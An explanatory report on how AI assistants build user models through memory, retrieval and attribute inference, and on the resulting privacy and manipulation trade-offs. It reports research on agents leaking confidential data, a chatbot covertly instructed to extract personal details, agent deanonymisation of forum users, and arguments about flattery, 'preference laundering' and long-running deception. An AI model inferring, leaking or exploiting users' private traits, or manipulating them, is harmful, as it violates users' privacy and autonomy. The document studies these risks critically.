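# User modelling by AI systems: how capability affects helpfulness, privacy and manipulation

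## What a user model is and how an assistant builds one

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini form a user model, a picture of the person they are answering. They build it from what the person has said, notes the assistant saved weeks or months earlier, and guesswork. The user model includes whatever the system holds or infers about that user, whether it is written down or only represented inside the network. Personalisation means changing an answer or an action because of the user model.

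A user model can make an assistant more helpful, meaning that its answers better serve what the user is trying to do. For example, the assistant can give a cook with coeliac disease recipes without wheat. The model also puts privacy at risk, since a fact that someone shared in one setting can turn up in another where it does not belong. It could also assist manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, because knowing what someone fears makes it easier to frighten them.

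Each assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text is called the prompt. The application around the model usually adds the company's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and often some notes about the user to the user's latest message. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

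A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, billions of numbers that almost never change because of what one user types. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide to AI memory, stresses this because the word "memory" suggests otherwise. The application sends the relevant history to the model again with each message, and without it the model would treat every message as the first. Companies do sometimes train later models on users' chats, but that is a separate process and isn't how an assistant learns that a particular user has a dog. Any information the model has about that user must be in the prompt or inferred from it.

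### Four forms of user model

The simplest form of user model is a fact the user states in the conversation. For example, if someone writes that they are vegetarian and asks what to cook, that statement stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation. It does not carry over to a new conversation unless the application has saved it. The user knows they shared this fact, but a user model can also contain information they don't know they revealed.

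A saved memory is text about a user that the application keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to the model in later ones. It may be a list of single sentences or a profile, which is a structured summary of the user's attributes and preferences. In both cases, the user or the system chose a piece of information to keep and put it into words.

Retrieval works without that step. The application keeps old conversations whole, or has access to the user's email and files, and searches them when they seem relevant to a new question. One common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a request for dinner ideas can bring up an old note about a gluten allergy, even though the request never mentioned gluten. An older OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, distinguished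 the two forms. A name or dietary preference that the user asked ChatGPT to keep was a saved memory, while a passing remark about liking Thai food could come back from the chat history when the user next asked about lunch.

The last form has no written record. If a user mentions a bad hip and visiting grandchildren, a model can write its answer for an older reader even though the user never gave an age. Working out a fact that a person did not state is called attribute inference. When it happens inside the network, the result exists only as numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt, so a settings page cannot list it. Deleting every saved memory does not prevent it either, because the model can pick up the same cues from the user's wording next time.

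### From a remark to a stored fact

These forms overlap, and an inference can end up in the written record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives an example. When a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana."

ChatGPT's model can call tools, which are programs that do a particular job during a conversation, such as generating an image or searching a file. One tool, named "bio", stores, updates and deletes memory entries. When the model sent it a sentence about the user, the tool added the sentence to that user's saved memories.

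Suppose the same user returns a month later and asks for music to play at a dinner. The application adds its saved entries to the prompt, so the model receives "User likes Nirvana" in the same form as the user's name or home town. The entry was a reasonable guess, because most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably like Nirvana. But it is worded as a fact, with no indication that the user could have been buying a present for a nephew or writing a pub quiz.

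If a system misjudges a user's taste in music, the result is a dull playlist. Loomba and Leong imagine a more serious mistake, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend and the system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy. Its next restaurant recommendation would then be based on a "fact" that the user never stated and may never have seen.

### What ChatGPT's saved memories contained

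Outsiders can't easily find out how often this happens, because only the company holds the records. Dash and colleagues obtained records through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 80 of them requested their histories and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The histories of 65 users contained saved memories. There were 2,050 entries in all, from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven in those conversations led to a saved memory.

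The researchers detected no user request behind 96% of the entries ChatGPT had created. They searched for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found them behind only 84 entries. A keyword search will miss some requests, especially since the phrases listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But it would need to have missed hundreds to change the result much. This didn't break OpenAI's rules, which allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

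The researchers classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The 28% figure is rough because they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The GDPR also defines personal data very broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person, so a lawyer could argue that nearly every entry saved under someone's account qualifies.

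Of the entries, 52% held psychological information, meaning something about the user's desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or other mental states. Most of this information was less intimate than the label suggests. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and that category included ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14%, or roughly 150 entries, some of which would make most people uncomfortable. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another example in the paper described a fear of failure over career decisions.

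Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a ChatGPT memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included memories ChatGPT had already saved. The paper's abstract describes this as 84% of memories being "directly grounded in user context", but the figure measures word overlap, not whether the memories were true to what the user said. The overlap fell to 63% when the researchers compared each memory only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they compared it only with the message that triggered it. They suggest that earlier memories may influence the wording of later ones. If so, a mistaken memory could help to produce more mistaken ones.

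Word overlap is a poor guide to accuracy, because a false memory such as "User is vegetarian" can share most of its words with its source, "my sister is vegetarian". The study's second test measured accuracy more directly. GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history, and judged 77% to be direct statements or paraphrases, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% to have weak support and 4% to have none. The Nirvana entry was among those with weak support. Some entries in the last two groups may have been accurate, because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

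So the written part of these user models was mostly faithful, with fewer than one in ten entries doubtful. That is a good record, but it is less reassuring when users did not ask for the entries and may not know which ones are wrong. The sample was also small, almost entirely from the United States and Europe, and nearly three-quarters male. The study could examine only what ChatGPT wrote down, not anything the model inferred about these people without saving it.

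### Memory in the main assistants in late 2026

OpenAI has since rebuilt its memory system, and its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the changes. ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in 2024, were notes that the model wrote during a conversation. OpenAI says these depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, but only 4% of entries in the donated data followed an explicit request. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called "dreaming", that reviews past chats and records what seems useful. The 2026 version bases the whole system on this process and revises entries over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a past one.

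One of OpenAI's own examples, chosen to show the feature at its best, illustrates how memory helps the user. A diver asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the diver's camera, housing and flash units and names a product that fits them.

The change also makes the study's figures a poor guide to the current ChatGPT. The newer design may hold more information, because a process that reads across a user's whole history can draw on messages from which the older system saved nothing. When Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on all the messages, including those, the models produced many more entries, and the share with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This experiment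 only simulated the older system.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Some users can still switch back to the older list of separate entries.

Anthropic made the opposite change in timing to Claude, which used to summarise conversations after they ended and now saves short files on separate topics while the user is chatting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for personal accounts, and users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old conversations. Gemini uses past chats to produce "personalised insights", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). An optional feature also draws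 on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, but Google's *Personal Intelligence* page excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Microsoft and Meta have made similar promises. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) quotes the head of Microsoft AI saying in 2025 that its Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are".

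The companies differ most over sensitive subjects. Claude does not save topics such as health, race, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting for them, and Anthropic says that some things, including criminal history and immigration status, never go into memory even if the user asks. Google tells users that Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise answers, and suggests a temporary chat for anything they want left out. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that its default makes Claude somewhat less useful. For example, Claude will remember a gluten allergy when planning meals only if the user has turned the setting on.

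All three now let users read and correct at least part of what the assistant has stored. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a summary page for Gemini that sorts details under headings such as relationships, work and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). OpenAI states that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details the system can still use, and that the list of sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

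Deleting a fact takes more work than reading it. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring up a subject less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from, and any other file or app that contains the same information. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the memories drawn from it, so the user has to delete those separately.

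Users can also move memories from one company's assistant to another's. Gemini has had an import tool since March 2026. Google's *Make the switch* explains that the user pastes a ready-made request into their old assistant, which writes a summary of their preferences, and then pastes the summary into Gemini. A line such as "User likes Nirvana" would transfer easily, but the message that prompted it would remain in the old account, so Gemini would have nothing to check the line against.

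## How greater capability could change the trade-off

An assistant uses only part of its user model in each answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a birthday dinner. Her gluten allergy and budget are relevant, but her divorce and antidepressants are not, and she would be upset if the assistant mentioned them in an invitation to her colleagues. The share of relevant personal facts an assistant uses is a rough measure of its usefulness, and the share of irrelevant or private facts it uses is a rough measure of harm.

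An ideal assistant would score 100% on usefulness and 0% on harm. Real assistants misjudge some facts, so telling them to use anything that might help tends to raise both scores, and telling them to be careful tends to lower both. A hypothetical model might be able to use 60% of the relevant facts while misusing 5% of the others, or 80% while misusing 15%, but do no better. Those two combinations lie on its frontier, the set of best available combinations, where improving one score means worsening the other. The operating point is the combination that a deployed system delivers. It may lie on the frontier, or behind it if the company has set the system up badly, for example at 60% and 15%.

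A more capable model could improve the trade-off between usefulness and harm, for example by using 80% of the relevant facts about a user while misusing only 5% of the others. But a company could also make its model more useful by accepting more harm, without improving the trade-off. Telling these cases apart requires comparing harm at the same level of usefulness.

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents talk through tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, with each agent holding the personal details of an invented person. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shared about 25% of the facts the task needed and 0.8% of those it should have withheld. Qwen3 4B, from Alibaba, shared about 46% and 4.7%, though it has half as many parameters. The paper concludes that more capable models leak more, but it measures capability by how much of the needed information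 a model shares, which is the same as measuring usefulness. The seven models in the study seem to follow a single trade-off between sharing needed facts and protecting private ones, so they can't show what happens when a model gets better at telling the two apart.

In *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model is given a task, a written privacy policy and a document about a user, while a second model tries to draw out both protected facts and those the task needs. The leading models withheld over 99% of the protected facts and still shared most of the relevant ones. Two lower-ranked models, each with 70 billion parameters, had very different results. Meta's Llama 3.3 withheld 98% of the protected facts but shared only 75% of the relevant ones, while the Swiss model Apertus withheld 58% and shared 82%. When the researchers added a privacy-checking step to Apertus, it withheld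 64% and shared 84%. Since both scores improved, the original set-up must have fallen short of the best available trade-off.

Some software has a setting for the balance between privacy and utility. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a method for removing personal details from what people send to a model, with a "Utility Priority" mode and a "Privacy Priority" mode. Switching modes changes the balance without changing the model.

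### Four abilities behind the word "capability"

A more capable model may be better at inferring traits, selecting facts, persuading people or acting on their behalf. These abilities need not improve at the same rate, and they shift the trade-off in different directions.

Attribute inference adds facts to the user model that the user never typed in. Some of these facts help the assistant adapt its answers. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on what a model can infer from people's writing, points out that an assistant should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics postgraduate. But the same ability lets an airline's chatbot guess a user's sexuality or ethnicity, which the user may not want. Better inference therefore gives an assistant more facts of both kinds, but doesn't by itself determine which ones the assistant will use.

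Selectivity, the ability to use a personal fact where it belongs and leave it out elsewhere, directly improves the trade-off, but it does not automatically come with larger model size. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models twelve weeks of synthetic app records for each of 150 users and asked for personalised answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5. The models did better when the researchers had already picked out the relevant records, so part of the difficulty lay in finding them. With the full records, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 2.42, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter version's 2.56.

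The graph measures misplaced information, so it does not capture persuasion. An assistant could press a lonely user to keep paying for a subscription and still have a harm score of zero, provided it mentioned only facts relevant to that decision. Manipulation therefore needs a separate measure. Persuasive skill can also help the user, as when someone who wants to stop smoking asks for a pep talk.

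The ability to act increases the privacy risk because an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools, can open a user's email and documents and send what it finds to other people. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent finds a confidential background check and passes details to the hiring manager. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each running in its own company's agent software. The researchers wrote the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents, so these figures overstate leak rates in ordinary use. The same model's leak rate could also differ by over ten percentage points depending on which company's agent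 software it ran in.

### A falling rate and a rising count

A lower misuse rate may not mean less harm. In a hypothetical case, a weak model holds 20 private facts about a user and misuses 10% of them, or 2 facts, while a strong model holds 200 and misuses 3%, or 6 facts. The strong model misuses three times as many facts even though its misuse rate is less than a third of the weak model's.

The count is the number of facts multiplied by the rate, so it falls only if the rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of facts grows. With ten times as many facts, the strong model would need a rate of 1% just to match the weak model's 2 facts. A test that gives every model the same 20 facts would miss this, because it holds constant the number of facts, which greater capability may change.

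Repeated use also increases the chance of a leak. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by between 4 and 19 percentage points, depending on the agent. If every run were an independent draw, the rise would have been larger, and an agent that leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one run would reach 86% after five. The smaller rise suggests that agents fail repeatedly on the same tasks and handle others safely almost every time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a check on each reply in a conversation can approve many replies and still miss the gradual disclosure of personal information and its later exploitation.

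A raw count can also mislead, because one misused diagnosis could lose someone a job, while six misused restaurant preferences might do no harm. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked personal preferences 85% of the time on average and credit-card information 17% of the time. If stronger models mostly make the milder mistakes, six leaks could be better than two. But not all of the agents' mistakes were mild, since they also leaked US social security numbers 29% of the time.

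### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument is mainly about manipulation. It has four premises:

1. More capable models infer more about their users.
2. Knowing more about a person makes it easier to influence that person.
3. Those who train or deploy the models gain from using that influence.
4. Users cannot detect it.

If all four premises are true, people should expect more manipulation as assistants improve. The argument needs every premise. A company with nothing to gain would have little reason to manipulate users, and customers who noticed the manipulation would complain or leave.

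*Language Models Model Us* defends the link between knowledge and influence by comparing a deceptive AI system to a con artist. A long con requires keeping the victim's trust for months, and one unbelievable claim can end it. To keep lying believably, the con artist needs a good idea of what the victim already believes. An AI system trying to deceive a user over a long period would face the same problem, so a better user model would make the deception easier to sustain.

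This is an argument by analogy. The post's experiment tested whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could guess traits such as gender and education from dating-profile essays. The post acknowledges that sophisticated deception would require much more, including a sense of the user's personality and credulity. The analogy also applies only to long deceptions. A scammer who emails a million strangers finds victims without knowing anything about them. Even if a con requires some knowledge of the victim, each further fact may not add influence.

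*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the idea much further. He expects that far more powerful models that followed people's lives for months or years could brainwash many of them into almost any ideology. He compares this with fears about propaganda on TikTok, and judges that an agent with years of knowledge about one person would be "dramatically more powerful". He worries most about governments, but also warns that AI companies could do this to their own customers, which is a striking warning from someone whose company sells an assistant with a memory. This is a forecast about future systems, and the essay offers no experiment on how much the personal knowledge would add.

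The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence so far on how much personalisation adds to persuasion as mixed, with some studies finding an increase of about three percentage points and others finding little or none. Some of the effect that people attribute to personal knowledge may also come from familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships for five days, and found that people's sense of closeness to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

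Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may reward manipulation even if the company doesn't intend it. If a flattering answer gets a higher rating than an honest one, training will favour flattery.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites research showing that people systematically underestimate what models can infer from their words. The summaries that assistants show their users don't fully solve this, since they can be incomplete. But researchers could detect manipulation that users miss by sending the same question from two accounts with different profiles and comparing the answers, which a single user cannot easily do. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if outside testing also fails to detect manipulation.

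### The optimistic argument

The optimistic argument is mainly about privacy, and has three premises:

1. More capable models judge better which facts are relevant.
2. They need less stored data to give a good answer.
3. They follow privacy instructions more reliably.

If these hold, the trade-off improves, and a company can offer the same usefulness with less harm. But it could instead use the improvement to offer more personalisation at the old level of harm.

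The premise about relevance is plausible because judging relevance depends on general understanding. A model has to know something about dinners and divorces to see that a user's allergy matters when planning a dinner but their divorce doesn't. Some larger models scored poorly in *LUNAR*, which is a reason for caution, but those scores show only that adding parameters doesn't reliably produce this ability.

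Zhou and colleagues tested how much personal detail models need. They took real messages that people had sent to chatbots, blanked out as many personal details as they could, and restored them step by step until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the original. GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details, and for another 8.6% a vaguer version was enough, such as "a city in the U.S." in place of New York. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, could do without only 19.3%.

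The gap is large, but it does not mean that GPT-5 would ask for less. When the researchers asked models to decide in advance which details to keep, even the strongest tended to keep too much. The test also covered single messages, and the software put blanked-out names and places back into the finished answers. That makes sense for a letter, which a model can write as well with a placeholder as with a name. The test is weaker evidence for cases like a diver's camera or a cook's allergy, where the detail changes the advice. Companies also have not responded to better models by storing less, as OpenAI's rebuilt memory system shows.

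The best support for privacy instructions comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested how well 20 models withheld protected facts and shared relevant ones. The share of protected facts withheld had a correlation of 0.75 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the share of relevant facts shared, the correlation was −0.29, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. So models that reasoned better tended to withhold more protected facts but were not clearly more useful. The researchers note that reasoning may not be the cause, because companies with strong models may also train them more carefully to behave well. The scoring searched the text for protected facts and could miss paraphrases, so some models may have revealed more than was measured.

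These models also had a written policy to follow. Most people will never write one for their assistant, so it has to work out from the situation what they would want kept private. Other tests are less encouraging. In *ConVerse* (2025), a test of assistants that make plans for a user while talking to other agents, GPT-5 leaked information in 85% of privacy attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 38%, but its plans were less useful.

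### The case for accepting the risk

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that companies should personalise despite the dangers. The usual training method combines many people's ratings into one standard. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everybody. Someone with minority preferences on tone, length and level of detail gets an assistant that doesn't suit them on any of the three.

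The paper accepts much of the pessimistic argument. It warns that a model that knows a person's values and emotional weak points could choose the appeal most likely to persuade that person. It also describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what a user wants until the system's goals look like the user's own. This shift would be especially hard to detect because the user would report being satisfied.

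Gârbacea nevertheless calls the risks "real but manageable" and argues that refusing to personalise also has drawbacks, because a uniform model imposes the majority's norms on everyone. The paper describes this as another form of manipulation. As evidence that uniform models shape opinion, it cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

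Under the proposed solution, "bounded personalization", assistants would adapt freely to a user's preferred tone, length and technical level. On political or emotionally charged subjects they would adapt only with transparency and user control, and facts and safety information would stay the same for everyone. This division is sensible, partly because adapting tone, length and technical level requires few sensitive facts. An assistant can learn that someone likes short answers without knowing anything about their health.

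The comparison with uniform models is less convincing. It shows that every assistant influences its users, but some kinds of influence are easier to check. A journalist can find and publish a slanted answer that an assistant gives everyone, whereas nobody else may ever see one tailored to a single person's fears. Whether "manageable" is the right word also depends on safeguards that the paper proposes but doesn't test, such as user models that people can inspect and limits on how one-sided personalised answers may become.

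The optimistic and pessimistic arguments could both be right, because greater selectivity might help a model both leak less and manipulate more. A model that can find the one fact in 200 that matters for a dinner could also find the one that would make a sales pitch work. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical future agents with years of memory and access to a user's email and calendar. Such an agent could help a user talking to a financial broker by explaining the jargon and checking the advice for conflicts of interest. It could also hide whatever it predicts the user would find distressing or too complex, and flatter their existing opinions.

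## Inferring what a user has not said

An assistant can learn a lot about someone without years of memory or access to their email. Language models acquire this ability in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word of a text. The next word depends partly on who is writing. After "I unlocked the car and put the bags in the", a British writer will probably continue with "boot" and an American with "trunk". If the writer spelled "colour" with a "u" two sentences earlier, a model that uses this clue will give "boot" a higher probability and make a smaller error. Training strengthens whatever reduces the error, so the network learns to track the writer's nationality even though nobody designed it to.

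The same goes for any trait that affects people's choice of words, such as age, education, mood or politics. *Language Models Model Us* describes the goal of pre-training as understanding writers well enough to predict what they write. That slightly overstates it, because tracking a trait that doesn't affect the text, such as the writer's blood group, doesn't help a model predict it.

The ability remains after later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, which is probably what the user wanted. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives a less comfortable example, in which someone complains online about getting stuck at a junction on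 their commute, waiting for a "hook turn". From that one remark, GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

### How weak cues add up

Few cues are as strong as the hook turn, but several weak ones can add up. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the initial odds that a person has some trait by a likelihood ratio for each cue. This ratio is how many times more often people with the trait produce the cue than people without it.

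Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users have coeliac disease, so the odds for any one user are 1 to 99. A user asks for a cake recipe with rice flour, which (in this invented example) people with the disease do five times as often as others. Later the user asks about iron tablets, with a ratio of 4, and mentions being tired all the time, with a ratio of 3. If the cues are independent, the calculation is:

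odds = (1/99) × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/99

probability = 60/(60 + 99) ≈ 38%

The probability rises from 1% to about 5% after the first cue, 17% after the second and 38% after the third. The guess is still probably wrong. It would be good enough for choosing which advertisement to show, but not for planning somebody's diet.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Here they probably aren't, since anyone who is low on iron may feel tired and ask about tablets, whatever the cause. If the tiredness adds nothing once the assistant has the question about tablets, its ratio is 1 instead of 3, and the estimate is 17%. A system that still multiplied by 3 would count the same evidence twice and be too confident. Correlation can also make multiplying understate the evidence, as when two cues are each common but people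 without the trait hardly ever produce both.

Language models do not write out this sum, but researchers have seen something like it inside them. *What gives you away*, a blog post about how models form impressions of users, reports one model's internal estimate of the user's gender. After a neutral message, the estimate was 94% male. "Dad of three" raised it to 99.6%, and "mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. The two phrases had equal weight, because 94% means odds of about 16 to 1, which "dad of three" multiplied by about 16 and "mum of three" divided by about 16. The results were lopsided because the estimate already strongly favoured male. Even so, a ratio of 16 is far too low, since most people would treat "mum" as close to proof that the user is a woman.

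That starting point is the model's default user, the person it assumes before it has any evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that three small open models defaulted to a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning, though with little confidence. But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, which belongs to the same family as one of those three, to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. So a model may have no single default, and the assumption it expresses can depend on how someone asks.

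### How accurate the guesses are

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of attribute inference by large language models. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to guess eight attributes of each writer. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). The researchers estimated that the models inferred these attributes about 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost.

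The answers counted as correct were guesses by members of the research team, who spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and noting what they could work out. The test used only the labels they felt at least "quite certain" about. The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's rate of agreement with careful human readers about traits that a human could find. The test doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be right about people whose comments gave the readers no idea. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. However, the human readers could see the name of each forum and use a search engine, while GPT-4 could not.

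GPT-4's knowledge made up for some of that. The readers rated the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 did better on items rated 4 than on items rated 3. Items rated 4 often took less reasoning but required the readers to look something up, such as where people sell a particular local drink, which a model doesn't need to do if it learned the fact in training.

An assistant can also ask questions, which someone reading old Reddit comments cannot. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a GPT-4 chatbot secretly instructed to find out the user's home, age and sex during friendly conversation. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. It guessed sex correctly 68% of the time, which is not much better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. Real people might also be more careful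 or more talkative than GPT-4 playing a user.

The dating-profile experiment in *Language Models Model Us* had more reliable answers to check guesses against, because the writers had stated their own traits on OkCupid. GPT-3.5 received about 300 words from each person. The table compares its accuracy with that of a baseline that used only how common each answer was.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | Baseline |
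|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| Education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

The last row shows why an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. About 93% of the writers were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been much more accurate than GPT-3.5. The model gave too little weight to this base rate and too much to cues in the essays. The essays did contain some information about sexuality. After the researchers adjusted the model's stated probabilities to match how often each answer was true, its error score fell from 0.42 to 0.18, below the baseline's 0.29, although its accuracy rose only to 70%.

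The dating-site essays were more than a decade old and might have been in GPT-3.5's training data. As a check, the researchers tested the model on newer essays that students had written on set topics, and its accuracy at inferring gender dropped from about 90% to 80%. People say more about themselves on a dating site than in a school essay, which may explain the whole difference.

### Whether stronger models infer more

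These two studies had different results on whether more capable models make more accurate inferences. In the Reddit study, accuracy rose from 51% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the 70-billion version, and GPT-4 was the most accurate. In the dating-profile study, a brief comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 found no clear difference, which surprised the researchers. The results may differ because the Reddit task drew on knowledge of the world, such as where drivers make hook turns, while guessing someone's gender from their writing style requires little of it.

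Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested the effect of size more directly by running ten open models on 525 synthetic texts that Staab and colleagues had published. Within both the Llama 2 family and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the larger model was more accurate. Across families, larger models were not always more accurate. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

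The amount of training data may matter more than model size. The Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), did better than Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion. But the two families also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. Neither the number of layers in the network nor the length of text a model can take in explained the results by itself. The study is also limited because all ten models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, a narrow range for a test of scale, and because Gemma 4 also judged the free-text answers, which may have helped its own score.

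A general-purpose model can also be less accurate than a specialised one. Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a much smaller 2019 model that they had trained on labelled Reddit posts. GPT-4o was slightly better at guessing gender (76% against 72%) and much worse at placing people in one of five age bands (41% against 66%). They tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts and RoBERTa on 700, so the gender difference could easily be chance, but the age difference is too large to dismiss. They chose GPT-4o anyway because it could guess any attribute without further training. That flexibility is perhaps the bigger change, because anyone can now ask for a guess about income or religion without first collecting thousands of labelled examples.

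In the newest comparison, stronger models inferred more about users. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested support chatbots, some with memory and some without, in conversations with simulated users. Each chatbot's model then inferred the users' attributes from the records. The study also gave the same records to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and both recovered more attributes than any of the original models, with and without memory. However, these two models had step-by-step reasoning switched on as well, and the study did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the model.

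For a user, it hardly matters whether the extra accuracy comes from reasoning or from a better network. Conversation records last, and a company or a thief can run a newer model on them, so a message that revealed nothing to the original assistant may be revealing later.

The amount of text also affects accuracy. Yu and colleagues had more than 250 people use a simulated social network, and GPT-4o's guesses were more accurate for those who had interacted more. An assistant that keeps longer records could therefore infer more about its users even if the model stayed the same.

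Overall, the evidence indicates that recent leading models infer more about a user from the same text than weaker models do, but parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model infers. Models may also have improved little since GPT-3.5 at inferring some traits that are easy to read from style.

### From traits to a name

Enough traits can identify one person. *Language Models Model Us* recounts an early case in which a version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment. Gwern has published a great deal online, so this doesn't show whether a model could identify an ordinary user.

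*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify less famous people. The researchers removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave the profiles to the agents. The agents named the correct person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names they gave were right. In the remaining cases, they mostly declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

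These people were easier to find than most. The researchers needed to know the true answers, so they chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and such users are not trying to hide their identity. The researchers also tested the agents on 33 transcripts of interviews with scientists about their research, which the publisher had already redacted. The agents identified an estimated 9 of the scientists. This test is more realistic, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of the exact number.

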